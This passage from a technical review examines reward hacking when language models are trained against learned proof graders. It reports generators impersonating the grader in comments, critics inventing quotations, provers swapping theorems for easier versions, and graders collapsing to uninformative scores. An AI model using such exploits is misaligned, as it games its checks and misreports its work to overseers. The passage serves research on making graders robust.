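Qu and colleagues saw a clearer loss when they added a search procedure to the trained generator. The procedure, taken from DeepSeekMath-V2, has the model grade its own solutions and revise the best ones. It raised the IMO-ProofBench score from 40% to 54% but lowered accuracy on the final-answer problems from 66.3% to 58.3%. They explain that the grading instructions lead the model to reject solutions that skip details, even when the answer is right, and replace them with solutions that look more rigorous but are sometimes less accurate. The harm depended on the model, since the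 same procedure raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.8%.

### What laboratories chose to reward

When DeepSeek trained its R1 model on mathematics, it rewarded correct final answers, which it checked with fixed rules rather than a learned grader. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company had seen reward hacking when it used neural reward models in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining those models would take more computation and complicate the process.

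DeepSeek did use learned graders for general requests, where no such rule exists. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. The failure it documents involved a helpfulness grader, so it is only indirect evidence about proof graders. A rule that checks answers can't grade a proof, so DeepSeek later trained a proof grader for DeepSeekMath-V2.

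Another team then used DeepSeekMath-V2 as a pass-or-fail grader to train its own olympiad model. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes this reward as closer to the real goal than checking answers, but "more vulnerable to judge artifacts". The team added a safeguard to stop the generator from earning reward through odd formatting or malformed input to the grader. The team also stored rare successes on hard problems and trained on them again, reasoning that they were safer to reuse because the grader had read the whole proof. This is risky because accepted proofs are most likely to be wrong on hard problems, and replaying a wrong proof reinforces the error more than once.

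Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, moved grading out of the training loop, though their reasons were cost and the risk that a weak generator may never write a proof worth rewarding. Before training, a model with a reference solution corrected another model's attempts, and the generator learned from the results. An attempt entered the training set only if several gradings all accepted it. Of the 2,130 attempts that passed, the researchers later removed ten because the final write-up answered a different problem from the one posed.

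## Tests of reference solutions, marking schemes and ensembles

A developer can make a grader harder to fool without retraining it, either by giving it a reference solution or marking scheme, or by combining the verdicts of several runs or models. Most tests of these defences use fixed sets of proofs. These tests measure how many grading errors a defence removes, but finding out whether the generator finds the remaining errors requires optimising against the grader.

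### The effect of each aid on marking errors

Ma and colleagues had eight models grade the ProofBench proofs with a reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither. The table shows how far, on average, each model's marks were from the experts', in points out of seven.

| Grader | Neither | Reference | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
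| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.63 | 1.86 | 1.35 | 1.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.95 | 3.19 | 3.19 | 3.21 |

With neither aid, o3's marks were 0.92 points too high on average. A reference roughly halved this excess, and with both aids it vanished.

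Among the weaker graders, DeepSeek R1 gained almost nothing from a reference solution alone, while GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Llama gained between 0.6 and 0.8 points, about twice as much as o3. A marking scheme helped every grader more than a reference did, except Llama, which gained equally from either.

Of the eight graders, only o3 did better with both a reference solution and a marking scheme than with the scheme alone. Adding the reference raised seven graders' average marks by 0.3 to 0.8 points. This helped o3, which had been marking 0.38 points too low with the scheme alone, but most of the others were already too generous. Marks may have risen because graders gave proofs credit for resembling the reference.

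### Why bad proofs benefit most

The aids change some marks more than others. For proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points, o3 without aids gave 1.7 points too many on average. For proofs that deserved 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 points fewer than it did with both aids. Without aids, its marks for both good and bad proofs were therefore closer to the middle of the scale.

Ma and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of judging progress. If a proof establishes three plausible lemmas and then stops, a grader that doesn't know how the problem is solved can't easily tell whether the lemmas are most of the solution or irrelevant to it. Consistent with this explanation, o3 without aids over-scored proofs by 1.4 points on problems it could not solve well itself.

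The effect was even clearer on two small models' proofs, most of which deserved no points. The aids cut o3's average grading error from 1.76 to 0.49 points and DeepSeek R1's from 3.65 to 0.75. This matters for over-optimisation because a generator working on a hard problem writes mostly bad proofs, which an unaided grader overrates the most.

A marking scheme can also reduce the false positive rate of a pass-or-fail grader. Mahdavi and colleagues at NVIDIA gave ProofBench's schemes to two such graders. Their published precision and recall imply that Qwen3-30B's false positive rate fell from about 40% to 15%, while its false negative rate rose from 9% to 15%. The false positive rate of the stronger gpt-oss-120b fell only from about 8% to 6%.

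The benefit did not carry over to 204 proofs from other 2025 competition sets. With a marking scheme, Qwen3-30B's precision rose only from 23% to 24%, and gpt-oss-120b's fell from 46% to 44%. Results for best-of-n selection are also mixed, as the aids improved selection for Ma and colleagues but not for the NVIDIA researchers.

### Unusual proofs, substitute schemes and open problems

A marking scheme describes an expected route to the solution, so a grader may mark down a valid proof that takes another route. Ma and colleagues tested this risk indirectly by changing the grader's instructions. Their normal prompt allows the grader to match an alternative argument to equivalent checkpoints, while their strict prompt tells it to penalise any departure from the scheme.

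The strict prompt increased o3's average error from 0.96 to 1.10 points and made its marks 0.30 points too low on average. It reduced the errors of Gemini and o4-mini, which had been too generous, by about 0.1 points. But under this prompt all three graders agreed less with the experts on how to rank proofs of the same problem, and best-of-n depends on that ranking. The experiment did not separate proofs with unusual methods from the rest, so it doesn't measure how often such proofs lose marks.

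Experts who reviewed Ma and colleagues' draft marking schemes saw two related faults. The schemes tended to give partial credit for steps in the official solution, even when a different approach had produced a weaker but still meaningful result. Many also gave points for merely stating a lemma, definition or formula, which a generator could exploit by stating the expected lemmas without proving them. Ma and colleagues revised their prompts in response, and their experts judged about 85% of the final schemes to be reasonable and of high quality.

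A grader's accuracy also depends on which marking scheme it receives. With a reference solution alone, o3's average error was 1.33 points, and adding the original scheme reduced it to 0.96. With new schemes written from the same prompt, the error was 1.16 when Gemini wrote the scheme and 1.20 when o3 did. The new schemes therefore kept only between a third and a half of the original scheme's benefit.

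The experts had consulted the original schemes while marking, so some of that benefit may come from shared conventions about partial credit rather than better detection of errors. The new Gemini scheme did not make o3 worse at ranking proofs, which supports this reading.

References and marking schemes are easiest to use on training problems with known solutions. They are unavailable for open research problems, where a reliable grader would be most valuable. A developer can substitute attempted solutions for the reference, but these may contain the same mistakes as the proof being graded. When Dang and colleagues did this with their strict grader, its false positive rate rose from 17% to 27%.

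### A reference-based grader in training

Ma and colleagues tested the aids on fixed proofs and in best-of-n selection, but did not train a generator against ProofGrader. In *H2R*, Tu, Li and Wen (2026) trained generators against a grader that had reference solutions. They used 105 problems, each with three linked questions, the last of which usually asks for a proof.

One of these problems concerns a piece that moves three squares in one direction and four in the other on an eight-by-eight board. The last question asks for a proof that no sequence of such moves can visit all 64 squares. Because the question states the conclusion, a generator can copy it after a series of invalid steps.

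The grader, o3-mini, compares each response with a human-written solution. It decides whether the response is correct and gives the reasoning a process score p from 1 to 5. A correct response earns

reward = 0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4).

Under what Tu and colleagues call a hard gate, an incorrect response gets no reward, however good its reasoning looks. They compared this with a soft gate, which gives incorrect responses some reward, and with no gate, where the reward is a weighted sum of correctness and process score.

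| Rule | Incorrect responses with a process score of 3 or more | Accuracy on 46 test problems |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Soft gate | 18.7% | 41.3% |
| Hard gate | 0% | 45.7% |

The researchers call the middle column the reward-hacking rate. The grader itself decided which responses were incorrect, so this is not a false positive rate. If o3-mini accepted a wrong proof, the proof would count as correct and not as reward hacking. The result supports giving no credit for polish when a proof fails, though the accuracy difference between no gate and the hard gate is about three test problems.

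Other evidence suggests that the training made the generators better at mathematics. The prompts included solutions to the earlier questions during training but not during testing. With solutions written by o3-mini, Qwen2.5-7B reached 84.5% on MATH-500, compared with 77.8% after ordinary GRPO on the same problems. MATH-500 problems have known answers, so the gain can't come from fooling o3-mini.

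Two of the researchers also marked 25 test responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. They agreed with o3-mini on 19 of 20 chosen at random and on four of five where o3-mini and GPT-4o had disagreed. In one of its two errors, o3-mini accepted an incorrect response. The audit was small and did not track the error rate during training. Every run kept the reference solutions, so the experiment can't show how much protection they provided.

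### Random and shared errors

Repeated grading addresses a different weakness, the variation between runs of the same grader. ProofGrader's average error was 0.98 points for a single run and 0.93 for the median of five runs. This improvement is much smaller than the 0.72 points that o3 gained from the two aids.

Ma and colleagues also tried longer workflows instead of repeated grading. In one, the grader first gave a pass-or-fail verdict with a list of errors, then used that list to choose a mark. This reduced o4-mini's average error from 1.37 to 1.25 points but increased o3's from 0.96 to 1.07. Asking the grader to reflect on its first assessment brought only small gains.

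The figures for the five o3 runs give a rough estimate of how much of the grader's error was random. The root-mean-square error, which weights large mistakes more heavily, was 1.265 for a single run and 1.169 for the mean of five. Let s² be the squared error common to all runs and r² the part that varies independently between runs. Averaging five runs divides only the second part by five, so

s² + r² = 1.265² and s² + r²/5 = 1.169².

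Solving these equations gives a common part of about 82% of the squared error. This is approximate, because Ma and colleagues averaged the errors problem by problem, and the common part includes any mistakes in the experts' marks. But it suggests that even an unlimited number of runs would only reduce the error to about 1.14.

The way a program combines the verdicts also matters. The mean uses every mark, but one very generous grader can raise it. A few extreme marks have little effect on the median. For five pass-or-fail verdicts, the median amounts to a majority vote. The strictest rule is to pass a proof only if every grader passes it or, with numerical marks, to take the lowest mark, which researchers call worst-case scoring.

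Suppose five graders each pass 30% of wrong proofs and 90% of correct ones. If all their errors are independent, the graders unanimously pass 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of wrong proofs. Now suppose all five always pass the same tenth of wrong proofs. To keep the average at 30%, each grader must pass about 22% of the other wrong proofs. In both cases, the graders' mistaken rejections of correct proofs are independent.

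| Rule | Wrong proofs passed, independent errors | Wrong proofs passed, shared blind spot | Sound proofs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Majority of five | 16% | 17% | 99% |
| All five | 0.24% | 10% | 59% |
| All ten | under 0.001% | 10% | 35% |

With the shared blind spot, requiring unanimous approval can't bring the false positive rate below 10%, and going from five graders to ten only means that more sound proofs are rejected. Fewer sound proofs are lost if the graders tend to reject the same ones, but the share lost is still at least the 10% that a single grader rejects.

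When all five graders must accept a proof for it to pass, more than 99% of the wrong proofs that pass come from the graders' shared blind spot. Optimisation rewards these proofs. If training raises their share of all wrong proofs from 10% to 50%, the ensemble's false positive rate also rises to 50%.

Requiring unanimity can even increase the incentive to write blind-spot proofs. A single grader gives a sound proof an average reward of 0.9 and a blind-spot proof a reward of 1. With five graders who must all agree, the sound proof's average falls to 0.59, while the blind-spot proof still gets 1. In the earlier model of training with a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of blind-spot to sound proofs by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in average reward. At β = 0.1, that factor rises from 2.7 for one grader to about 60 for five. With a majority vote among the five,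 it is only about 1.1.

If graders usually miss an error, a majority vote misses it even more often. For example, if each of five checks independently misses an error 70% of the time, a majority vote misses it 84% of the time, whereas a rule that rejects the proof if any check objects would catch it 83% of the time. The better rule therefore depends on whether the errors that graders still miss are hard to notice or impossible for any of them to detect.

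### Ensembles of preference graders

The first systematic tests of ensembles against over-optimisation used preference graders and ordinary instructions, with no mathematical proofs. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five graders on the same data from different random starting points. A larger grader with 7 billion parameters supplied both the training labels and the measure of true quality. The study compared the five graders' mean score, their lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance between graders.

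Best-of-n selection showed no over-optimisation with the two conservative rules, even at n = 12,500. The mean did over-optimise when the researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training pairs. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Combining them with a small KL penalty prevented it, whereas a single grader needed a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably reduced true quality.

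Ensembles improved final quality in best-of-n by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with mislabelled data. The larger gain with mislabelled data fits the idea that ensembles are best at cancelling accidental errors, which vary from one grader to the next.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) reports a less hopeful conclusion from human preference data on summaries and dialogue. It compares ensembles of graders that shared a pretraining run with ensembles of graders that were pretrained separately. The separately pretrained ensembles were more diverse and usually worked better. In best-of-n selection of summaries, a larger grader rated the selected summary above the original model's output 90% of the time with separately pretrained graders, 87.3% with graders that shared pretraining, and 85.3% with a single grader.

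During reinforcement learning, all the graders in an ensemble sometimes rewarded the same fault. The share of assistant answers written as lists grew to about 50%, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that format. Summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves the outputs far from the graders' training data, where the graders can all extrapolate in the same wrong way. When they do, disagreement between the graders can't be used to detect the fault.

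They also found that the larger grader, trained on the same preference data as the ensemble, detected less over-optimisation than a separate language model that had not seen that data. A proof checker that shares training data or tendencies with the graders could likewise make an ensemble look safer than it is.

Coste and colleagues found that worst-case scoring, which uses the lowest score in the ensemble, was effective. Eisenstein and colleagues found it generally inferior to the alternatives, with the mean usually at or near the top. Later work has reduced the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews methods that attach several scoring components to one shared network or average the parameters of several graders. These methods can reduce diversity, since graders that share most of a network may also share its errors.

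### Mixed proof graders

Mahdavi and colleagues at NVIDIA averaged correctness scores from different models, a seemingly natural way to diversify proof grading, to select among o4-mini's proofs. The ensembles generally did no better than the best single model. The exception included a small grader trained on proofs from the same collection, which may have given it information about those proofs that the other graders lacked.

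Different models can also agree on a wrong verdict. Three inexpensive graders in Grayzel's audit all passed the same 45 wrong proofs. The graders in Moshkov and colleagues' IMO system gave too much credit on two problems, and so did a separate jury of models.

Averaging a grader's repeated verdicts can hide useful information. The NVIDIA researchers found that when a grader passed a wrong proof, often at least one of its sampled judgements had identified the mistake. They therefore had the model compare several judgements of a proof and choose the best. This raised the precision of gpt-oss-120b on the 204 competition proofs from 46% to 54% but lowered recall from 99% to 91%. The method did not improve best-of-n selection.

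### Rejecting a proof after one objection

A simpler way to use a minority judgement is to reject a proof if any check finds an error. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule on fixed proofs. The rule improved grading performance steadily as the number of checks grew, while taking a majority vote over repeats of the same check left it almost unchanged.

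Their most efficient version divides the proof into smaller parts:

1. The grader checks the whole proof.
2. If it finds no error, a program splits the proof in half and the grader concentrates on each half separately.
3. If both halves pass, the program splits them again.
4. The proof passes only if no check finds an error.

Each proof needs at most seven checks, and obviously faulty proofs need only one. DeepSeekMath-V2's search procedure uses 64 checks per proof.

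On the 1,000 proofs of IMO-GradingBench, the procedure reduced GPT-5-mini's false positive rate from about 34% to 18%, while its false negative rate rose from 8% to 15%. The remaining false positives suggest that repeated checks often miss the same errors. The grader reads each passage about three times, once in the whole proof, once in a half and once in a quarter. If each reading independently missed an error 34% of the time, all three would miss only about 4% of errors. Some proofs are too short to divide fully, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

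Errors in the expert labels explain part of the apparent loss of sound proofs. The researchers reviewed 20 proofs that experts had marked correct but GPT-5-mini rejected under this procedure. In ten of them, the grader had found a critical error that the experts had missed. Six had minor faults, and the other four objections were baseless. For the much weaker Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. The procedure therefore suits a grader whose objections are usually sound, but it rejects too many good proofs if the grader often reports faults that do not exist.

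Huang and colleagues also used the procedure to check solutions in a problem-solving system and report better accuracy and efficiency on difficult competition problems. This tests the procedure under optimisation, but not against a generator that trains for hundreds of steps and can learn what all the checks miss.

Dividing proofs more finely can make a grader reject many more sound ones. In another test on the ProofBench proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues at NVIDIA had gpt-oss-120b divide each proof into steps and pass it only if every step passed. Their published rates imply that the number of wrong proofs accepted fell from about 26 to about 4 out of 335, while the number of sound proofs accepted fell from about 74 to about 34 out of 94.

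### Checking research proofs in parts

A proof can also be divided into parts without a reference solution. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, have a language model rewrite a proof as small modules in ordinary language. Each module lists its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument connecting them. The model then checks each module separately, taking the conclusions of earlier modules as given. A final step discards objections too minor to count. The process can run k times, and the proof passes only if every run accepts it.

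In one proof of an IMO problem, an early lemma showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treated this as showing that all nonzero members had the same sign, which doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The error is easier to see when a module states exactly what the earlier lemma proved.

The baseline for this method was the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, reading the whole proof. On 200 competition proofs with eight runs each, both found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method raised fewer false alarms. It also found considerably more errors in 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a total of 109 mistakes. These results show that a grader can get better at checking research mathematics without a reference solution.

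Barkallah and colleagues tested fixed proofs and papers, so their results don't show how well the method would work against a generator trained to pass it. The model may also alter a proof while translating it into modules. The researchers use an optional repair step to compare the two versions.

The parts of a proof may each look plausible but not fit together. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system for research in mathematics and theoretical computer science, therefore reviews the assembled proof as well as its sections. The reviewers look for omitted cases, notation that changes meaning between sections, and a conclusion that differs from the original statement. One concrete fatal defect is enough to reject the proof, even if other reviewers approve it.

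In the Lean training experiment of Milikic and colleagues, a two-stage grader that required two graders to agree passed a growing share of the prover's wrong proofs.

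## Tests of retrained graders and of formal proof checking

A generator trained against a fixed grader has all of training to learn which errors the grader misses. To counter this, a developer can retrain the grader on the flawed proofs it accepted, or use a proof assistant such as Lean to check the logic.

### Learning from the proofs that fooled the grader

In each round of retraining, the developer trains the generator against the current grader, collects the generator's proofs, obtains reliable labels for them, and trains the next grader on those labels. If the generator has learned to "prove" that n² + n is even by checking examples, the next grader's training data will include many such proofs labelled wrong. Once the new grader rejects them, the generator has to exploit a different flaw in the grader or write sound proofs.

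The labels used to retrain a grader must come from something more reliable than the grader, as with the audits that Moya and colleagues used to correct training. School problems with known answers are an easy source. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues used such problems to test retraining at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). In their simplest experiment, the generator's only reward was the grader's score, and each round ran until the generator's accuracy fell below 20%. The researchers then sampled equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the whole round, added them to the grader's training data, and trained a new grader from the original starting point.

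Over-optimisation generally took longer to appear in later rounds, with graders ranging from a ten-thousandth of the generator's size to the same size. The exception was a grader a thousandth of the generator's size, for which the delay shortened at some point before increasing again. Among graders up to a hundredth of the generator's size, larger ones needed fewer rounds before training could run for 8,000 steps without a collapse, though a longer run might still have caused one.

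In the main experiment, training also rewarded the generator for finding the grader's blind spots. The generator earned reward for convincing the grader of correct solutions when prompted to be helpful, and of wrong ones when prompted to be "sneaky". The errors in the sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. Early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while the only flaw in a later one was that it turned a sentence into the wrong equation.

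Retraining did not always make the grader more robust. Under a different reward rule, the number of steps needed to fool it did not rise consistently. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions had come to differ in style, so the grader could separate them without learning to find errors. In the main experiment, a grader as large as the generator did not become more robust either. The researchers suggest that a generator similar to its grader can more easily simulate the grader's mistakes. This is a concern for systems in which one model both writes and grades proofs.

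### How DeepSeekMath-V2 trained its grader

Proofs have no answer key, so Shao and colleagues started with expert marks and gradually replaced them with automatic labels:

1. They collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs. A model wrote and revised proofs, and experts marked a sample as 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. They trained the grader by reinforcement learning to predict these marks. Its reward was one minus the distance between its mark and the expert's.
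3. A grader could still earn full reward by rejecting a wrong proof for an invented reason. Experts therefore marked the grader's written analyses too, and the researchers used these marks to train an analysis checker. It judges whether the reported flaws exist and justify the mark. Multiplying the grader's reward by the checker's score raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the checker itself, without reducing the accuracy of the marks.
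4. The generator started from the grader's parameters. It learned to write a proof followed by an assessment of that proof, and earned reward for both.
5. The improved generator wrote new proofs, which the researchers labelled and used to retrain the grader.

The proof's mark makes up 76% of the generator's reward, and the generator's assessment of its own proof makes up the other 24%. The generator earns the most for its assessment when it gives the proof the same mark as the grader and describes only real flaws. The table covers only the case where the written part of the assessment gets full marks.

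| Grader's mark | Generator's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator gains by admitting an error only when the grader also catches it. If the grader passes a wrong proof, the generator earns 1.00 for calling the proof complete but only 0.76 for marking it zero. The honesty reward therefore favors agreement with the grader, and it discourages honesty when the grader misses an error.

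To produce the automatic labels in step 5, the grader analyses each proof n times. The analysis checker examines every analysis that reports a flaw, and a majority vote decides whether the report is valid. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest mark given, that mark becomes the label. If no analysis reports a genuine flaw, the label is 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced expert marks entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no agreement rate.

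This procedure can teach a grader to catch errors that it usually misses. If one analysis has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that 64 independent analyses all miss it is about 4%, so the label is far more reliable than a single verdict. However, more analyses do not help if the grader can never detect the flaw, and the resulting label of 1 also trains the next grader to pass the proof.

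### Expert marks and the grader's own marks

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 starts with 64 proofs and analyses each one 64 times. It then runs up to 16 rounds of revision. In each round, it takes the 64 best proofs and revises each in response to eight of its analyses, writing a new proof for each analysis. It can therefore write more than 8,000 candidates for one problem. The search ends early if a proof passes all 64 analyses.

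Experts then marked the highest-scoring proofs. They judged that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. Its Putnam score was 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human. It also solved four of the six problems from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on another.

These marks are good evidence because the experts judged proofs that had survived strong selection by the grader. If the grader had common blind spots on such problems, the search would probably have found proofs that exploited them. Shao and colleagues also report that when the system failed to solve a problem, it typically identified the real faults in its proof. But 20 fully solved problems are too few to rule out rare blind spots. Even if all 20 accepted proofs were sound, up to 14% of accepted proofs could be wrong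 at the 95% confidence level. The researchers also did not train a generator against a frozen grader for comparison, so the results don't show how much retraining contributed.

Other results depend on the system's own grader. On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese school competition, the final grader rated DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs above those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, the grader's marks rose as the generator made more revisions. The marks would rise if the mathematics improved, but also if the revisions removed only the flaws the grader could detect. The generator was also developed from a version of the grader, so both may miss the same errors, and a majority vote over 32 verdicts can still miss them.

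### Wider training data

A retrained grader may also learn too narrowly from the latest generator's mistakes. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by varying the problems, the models that wrote the proofs and the methods those models used. Some models wrote proofs from scratch, while others reworded official solutions or filled in steps that the researchers had removed. Filling in steps tends to produce subtle errors inside an otherwise normal proof.

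Language models supplied most of the labels. Three models gave five verdicts on each proof, and the researchers kept a proof only if all five agreed. People then checked a sample from each batch, and the researchers threw out any batch with too many disagreements. The accepted batches agreed with human judgement 94.3% of the time. The final set had 20,904 labelled proofs and took less than 100 hours of human checking, compared with an estimated 1,200 hours or more for full human marking.

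As with DeepSeek's automatic labels, a wrong proof that all three models accept can enter the training set labelled as sound. The human check limits how often this happens but doesn't correct the individual labels.

Training raised an 8-billion-parameter grader's accuracy on 238 human-marked proofs from 71.6% to 76.8%, and a 32-billion-parameter grader's from 72.5% to 82.4%. The results by type of error imply that the smaller grader passed about 56% of wrong proofs before training and about 43% after, while it continued to pass about 90% of sound proofs. Nearly all of its improvement therefore came from catching more wrong proofs.

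Variety did seem to help. Another grader, trained from the same base model on about 3,000 human-marked proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, scored 82.0% on that corpus's own test but only 64.6% on the 238 proofs, worse than the untrained model. The ProofVerifier grader of the same size scored 75.7% on the corpus's test and 76.8% on the 238 proofs. It also improved best-of-n selection on 18 competition problems with 48 proofs each. Yang and colleagues did not train a generator against it, so it is unknown how well it would resist over-optimisation in training.

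### Training a critic for a frozen grader

Debate training leaves the grader unchanged and trains a critic to point out the generator's errors. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on problems similar to those in the AIME. A model related to Gemini 2.5 Flash was both generator and critic, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the grader. For each solution, the grader read the critic's objections and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour and the critic's was the rest, so neither reward used the true answers.

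Without a critic, the grader's score kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the grader or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The grader's analyses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the grader's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the generator trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Keeping accuracy from collapsing may matter more in practice than the higher peak, because a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop training.

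The comparison doesn't fully separate the critic's effect from that of slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. But in preliminary tests, a frozen critic gave results similar to or worse than those with no critic, which suggests training the critic is important.

The critic can also exploit the grader. In early experiments with no length limit, it won almost every debate by writing long objections, which the grader favoured. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance, but they leave little room to explain a subtle gap in a long proof. When the researchers weakened the grader, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the generator of misreading problems. Letting the generator reply made the weakened grader more reliable.

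*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate without further training helps only when the critic is better than the grader at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training raised accuracy but worsened exploitation of the grader.

All these results concern final answers. Debate might work better on proofs, because one genuine flaw is enough to reject a proof, whereas a faulty solution can still end in the right answer. But the critic can't point out a flaw it doesn't recognise, and here the critic and the generator were the same model.

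### When training a grader goes wrong

Training a grader can fail, particularly if the same model is also the generator. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to write programs and to score pairs of its own programs, using tests to supply the true labels. They describe two ways this training can collapse.

In the "Safe Bet Collapse", the model gives every program a middling score. If the reward is one minus the distance from the true label, a score of 0.5 always gets a reward of 0.5, so the model can avoid very low rewards without learning to tell good programs from bad ones. The fix was to give no reward unless the score was within 0.2 of the true label.

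In the "Empty Solution Loop", the model raises its reward for scoring programs by writing empty or plainly wrong ones, which are easy to grade correctly. The researchers prevented this by training the model to score only pairs that included at least one correct program.

DeepSeekMath-V2's reward has a weaker form of the same incentive. A generator that can't solve a problem receives 0.24 for a worthless proof that it correctly scores as zero. But a sound proof receives about four times as much, so this strategy helps only when the generator has no better option.

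Despite these risks, scoring the model's current programs during training worked better than scoring a fixed set from the original model in experiments by Singh and colleagues. This supports the idea of retraining, at least where tests can supply reliable labels.

A grader can also collapse when it trains alone. In ProofVerifier, the grader's reward depended only on its final verdict, and even random verdicts are right about half the time. Early in training, the grader tended to accept proofs with little explanation. A standard version of GRPO gives every response the same total weight, so each word of a short response counts for more. This reinforced brief acceptances until the grader wrote almost no reasoning. Giving every word equal weight instead led to long, repetitive analyses.

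Yang and colleagues stabilised training by combining the two weightings. They also used another language model to withhold reward from analyses with loops, malformed comments or abrupt conclusions. This filter flagged only 0.6% to 2.0% of analyses in one sample, but without it, severe degradation often followed within five to ten steps of the first signs.

### What Lean can check

A formal proof avoids much of this difficulty. The generator writes both the theorem and the proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that the proof follows from the rules of logic and the permitted assumptions. Persuasive wording doesn't affect this check, so Lean rejects the proof that only checks examples to conclude that n² + n is always even.

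Lean can therefore supply training rewards with very few false positives about whether a proof is logically valid. The learned predictors of Lean's verdict described earlier save time but bring back some false positives. Lean can also give more detailed feedback than pass or fail. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) used Lean's error reports to reward individual steps. In a failed proof, steps before the first error got one score, and the faulty step and everything after it got another.

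This brought modest gains. With 64 attempts per problem, one model's success rate on the miniF2F test problems rose from 56.7% to 59.2%. On ProofNet, a set of theorems from undergraduate textbooks, it stayed at about 19%. Rewarding individual steps also weakens the guarantee, because only a complete proof establishes the theorem and Lean can accept a step that brings the proof no closer to completion.

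### Proving a different theorem

Lean checks a proof against the formal statement it receives, which may not match the theorem the user intended. If the user wants to prove that n² + n is even for every n, but the formal statement covers only n = 4, a one-line calculation is a valid proof. Lean correctly accepts this proof, even though it doesn't establish the result for other values of n.

Like the prose generators that An and colleagues observed, a formal prover may change the statement to make it easier. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) observed this in *GAR*, where they trained a prover together with a model that combined existing problems into harder ones. A third model translated these problems into Lean, and the prover made 16 attempts at each formal statement. In its reasoning, the prover sometimes replaced the statement with a simplified version and proved that instead.

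The researchers measured the share of statements that at least one of the 16 attempts had changed. In a run with no penalty for such changes, the share rose quickly.

| Training step | Statements changed at least once |
|---|---|
| 0 | 42.9% |
| 1 | 48.2% |
| 2 | 60.4% |
| 3 | 71.8% |
| 4 | 74.1% |

If every attempt had the same independent chance of changing the statement, a chance of about 8% would be enough to produce the 74.1% figure, which is not the share of proofs that changed their statements. The problems were also becoming harder, which may have made simplified statements more common. Still, changing a theorem to make it easier to prove is a clear way to earn undeserved reward.

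With a penalty, the share stayed below 40% throughout. Wang and colleagues halved the prover's reward for a changed statement instead of removing it, because they feared a complete ban would suppress useful self-correction. In the final tests, they counted every proof with a changed statement as wrong. By that standard, training with the penalty raised one prover's success rate on miniF2F from 77.9% to 80.3%. With ordinary GRPO, it was 77.5%.

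A program can prevent such substitutions by comparing the submitted theorem with the original, but this comparison doesn't show whether the original formal statement was a faithful translation. In an experiment described in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), a model already wrote well-formed Lean before training but mistranslated a substantial fraction of statements. It tended to drop quantifiers such as "for every" or replace a general symbol with a particular number, which turns a theorem about every n into a theorem about one example.

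### Loopholes around the checker

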